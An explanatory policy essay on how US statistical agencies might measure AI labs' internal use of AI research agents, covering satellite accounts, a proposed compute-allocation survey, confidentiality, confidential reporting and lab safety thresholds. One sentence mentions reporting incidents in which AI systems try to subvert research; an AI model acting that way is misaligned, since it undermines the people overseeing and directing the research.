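The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) has promised figures on AI production, though not specifically on in-house use. In June, its director announced that the agency would publish experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy by the end of the year (Arora, 2026). He said AI production includes data-centre construction, algorithm development and energy use. BEA's page on new statistics, updated after 29 September, still listed the release as planned for 2026. The page now refers to the "SI economy" because an executive order of that date replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence"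 throughout the executive branch.

A regular satellite account would be a larger project. Highfill and colleagues explain that BEA would first choose the product categories that include AI, then estimate AI's share of each, and finally use its supply and use tables to work out each industry's contribution. For instance, if a software category had $500 billion in sales and outside data suggested that 8% was AI, BEA would record $40 billion as AI.

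The second step is the hardest. BEA prefers data from other government agencies to private data, which are less representative and have lower response rates. For AI it would probably have to buy market data or use the published accounts of companies such as Nvidia, which do not always separate American from foreign production. BLS figures on jobs and wages could help with software, but workers in the relevant occupations, such as data scientists, also do work unrelated to AI.

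Highfill and colleagues write that the account would need its own economists, computer specialists and administrators, and possibly purchased data and outside experts, but they do not estimate its cost. Funding for such accounts usually comes from Congress or another agency, and a new account often takes years to develop. Even an established account may not be updated every year. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Digital Economy* page lists no estimates from its digital economy satellite account since December 2023, when the bureau published figures up to 2022.

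Korinek and McKelvey argue in *Where is AI in GDP statistics?* that agencies should start on AI satellite accounts now. A separate figure for algorithm development would be an improvement, because it could distinguish AI labs' research from that of drug companies and carmakers. But Highfill and colleagues note that satellite accounts use methods consistent with the official statistics. The accounts would therefore still record Lab B's research at cost.

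BEA could publish physical quantities next to the dollar figures, such as chip-hours used by agents, the number of researchers and gains in algorithmic efficiency. These would not change the GDP estimate, so BEA could report them without first deciding what a discovery was worth.

### Questions for a survey

Existing research surveys do not separate computing for agents from other research costs. The National Science Foundation could add a question asking companies that train AI models to divide their computing costs among serving customers, final training runs, experiments, and agents working on the company's own research. The table shows how the $10 billion lab, which has no customers, might answer.

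| Computing, $ billion | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0 | 0 |
| Final training runs | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Experiments | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| Agents doing research | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| Total | 7.0 | 7.0 |

The lab's total research spending is $10 billion in both years, so the existing statistics would show no change. The new question would show that spending on agents had risen 14-fold. It would not detect better agents running on the same chips, so the survey should also ask how much work the agents did and how researchers judged its value.

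Only a few labs would need to answer these questions, so an agency could ask them every quarter and get results sooner than from an annual survey. But with so few labs, it is harder to publish the results without revealing one lab's figures to another. If the agency reported that two labs together spent $10 billion on agents, a lab that had spent $4 billion would know that its rival had spent $6 billion. The agency might have to combine the leading labs' figures with those of smaller developers, publish only growth rates, or give the figures to officials without publishing them.

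Current official efforts focus on the labour market rather than on labs' in-house use of AI. According to Economic Innovation Group's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the Trump administration's AI Action Plan asks BLS, BEA and the Census Bureau to study how AI affects the labour market. The plan and two bills in Congress would bring this work together in an AI Workforce Research Hub. The hub could tell officials whether AI was replacing accountants, for example, but it would not necessarily ask labs about their own research.

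A proposal from Brookings, a Washington think tank, includes an index of generative AI use that would combine government surveys with usage records from AI providers. It also includes common standards for measuring use and a task force drawn from several agencies. The aim is to track adoption by industry and region. Providers' records could separate their own researchers from their customers, so the same system could measure in-house use with little extra work.

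### Reporting in confidence

Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly with only industry-wide totals made public. They suggest starting with how computing is divided, the capital share, AI's role in high-stakes decisions, and incidents in which AI systems try to subvert research. The first two would give economists much of what they need to study in-house use.

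Labs have commercial reasons to keep this information private. Figures on how a lab divides its computing would show rivals how many chips it has and how productively it uses them. Detailed staff figures could reveal which projects the lab considers most important, and published salaries could cause resentment among employees or draw public criticism. Confidential reporting would remove much of this risk, but labs would still have to trust the government to keep their answers secret.

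Existing laws require much less. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large frontier developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. A lab can do this without reporting how much computing its agents use or how much faster its research has become. The EU's AI Act requires some disclosure of computing for the systems it covers, but the computing used to train a model is weak evidence of what the model later does inside the lab.

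Labs have also set thresholds for themselves. Anthropic's safety policy includes one for AI that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year. OpenAI's includes one for models that help as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. To apply either threshold properly, a lab has to estimate how much AI speeds up its research, so it should already have some of the evidence a government would ask for.

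Chan and colleagues warn that companies might understate automation to avoid intervention, so a government would need to check the labs' answers. Outside auditors could compare a sample of job records with what the lab reported, and an independent group could run the staff survey using the same questions at every lab.

Even accurate figures could arrive too late, because most of the proposed measures record automation that has already happened. Chan and colleagues also describe a case in which agents do almost all of a lab's research but people must still choose its direction, so progress might speed up only a little. If a new model could make those choices too, research could accelerate dramatically while the reported level of automation rose by only a few percentage points.
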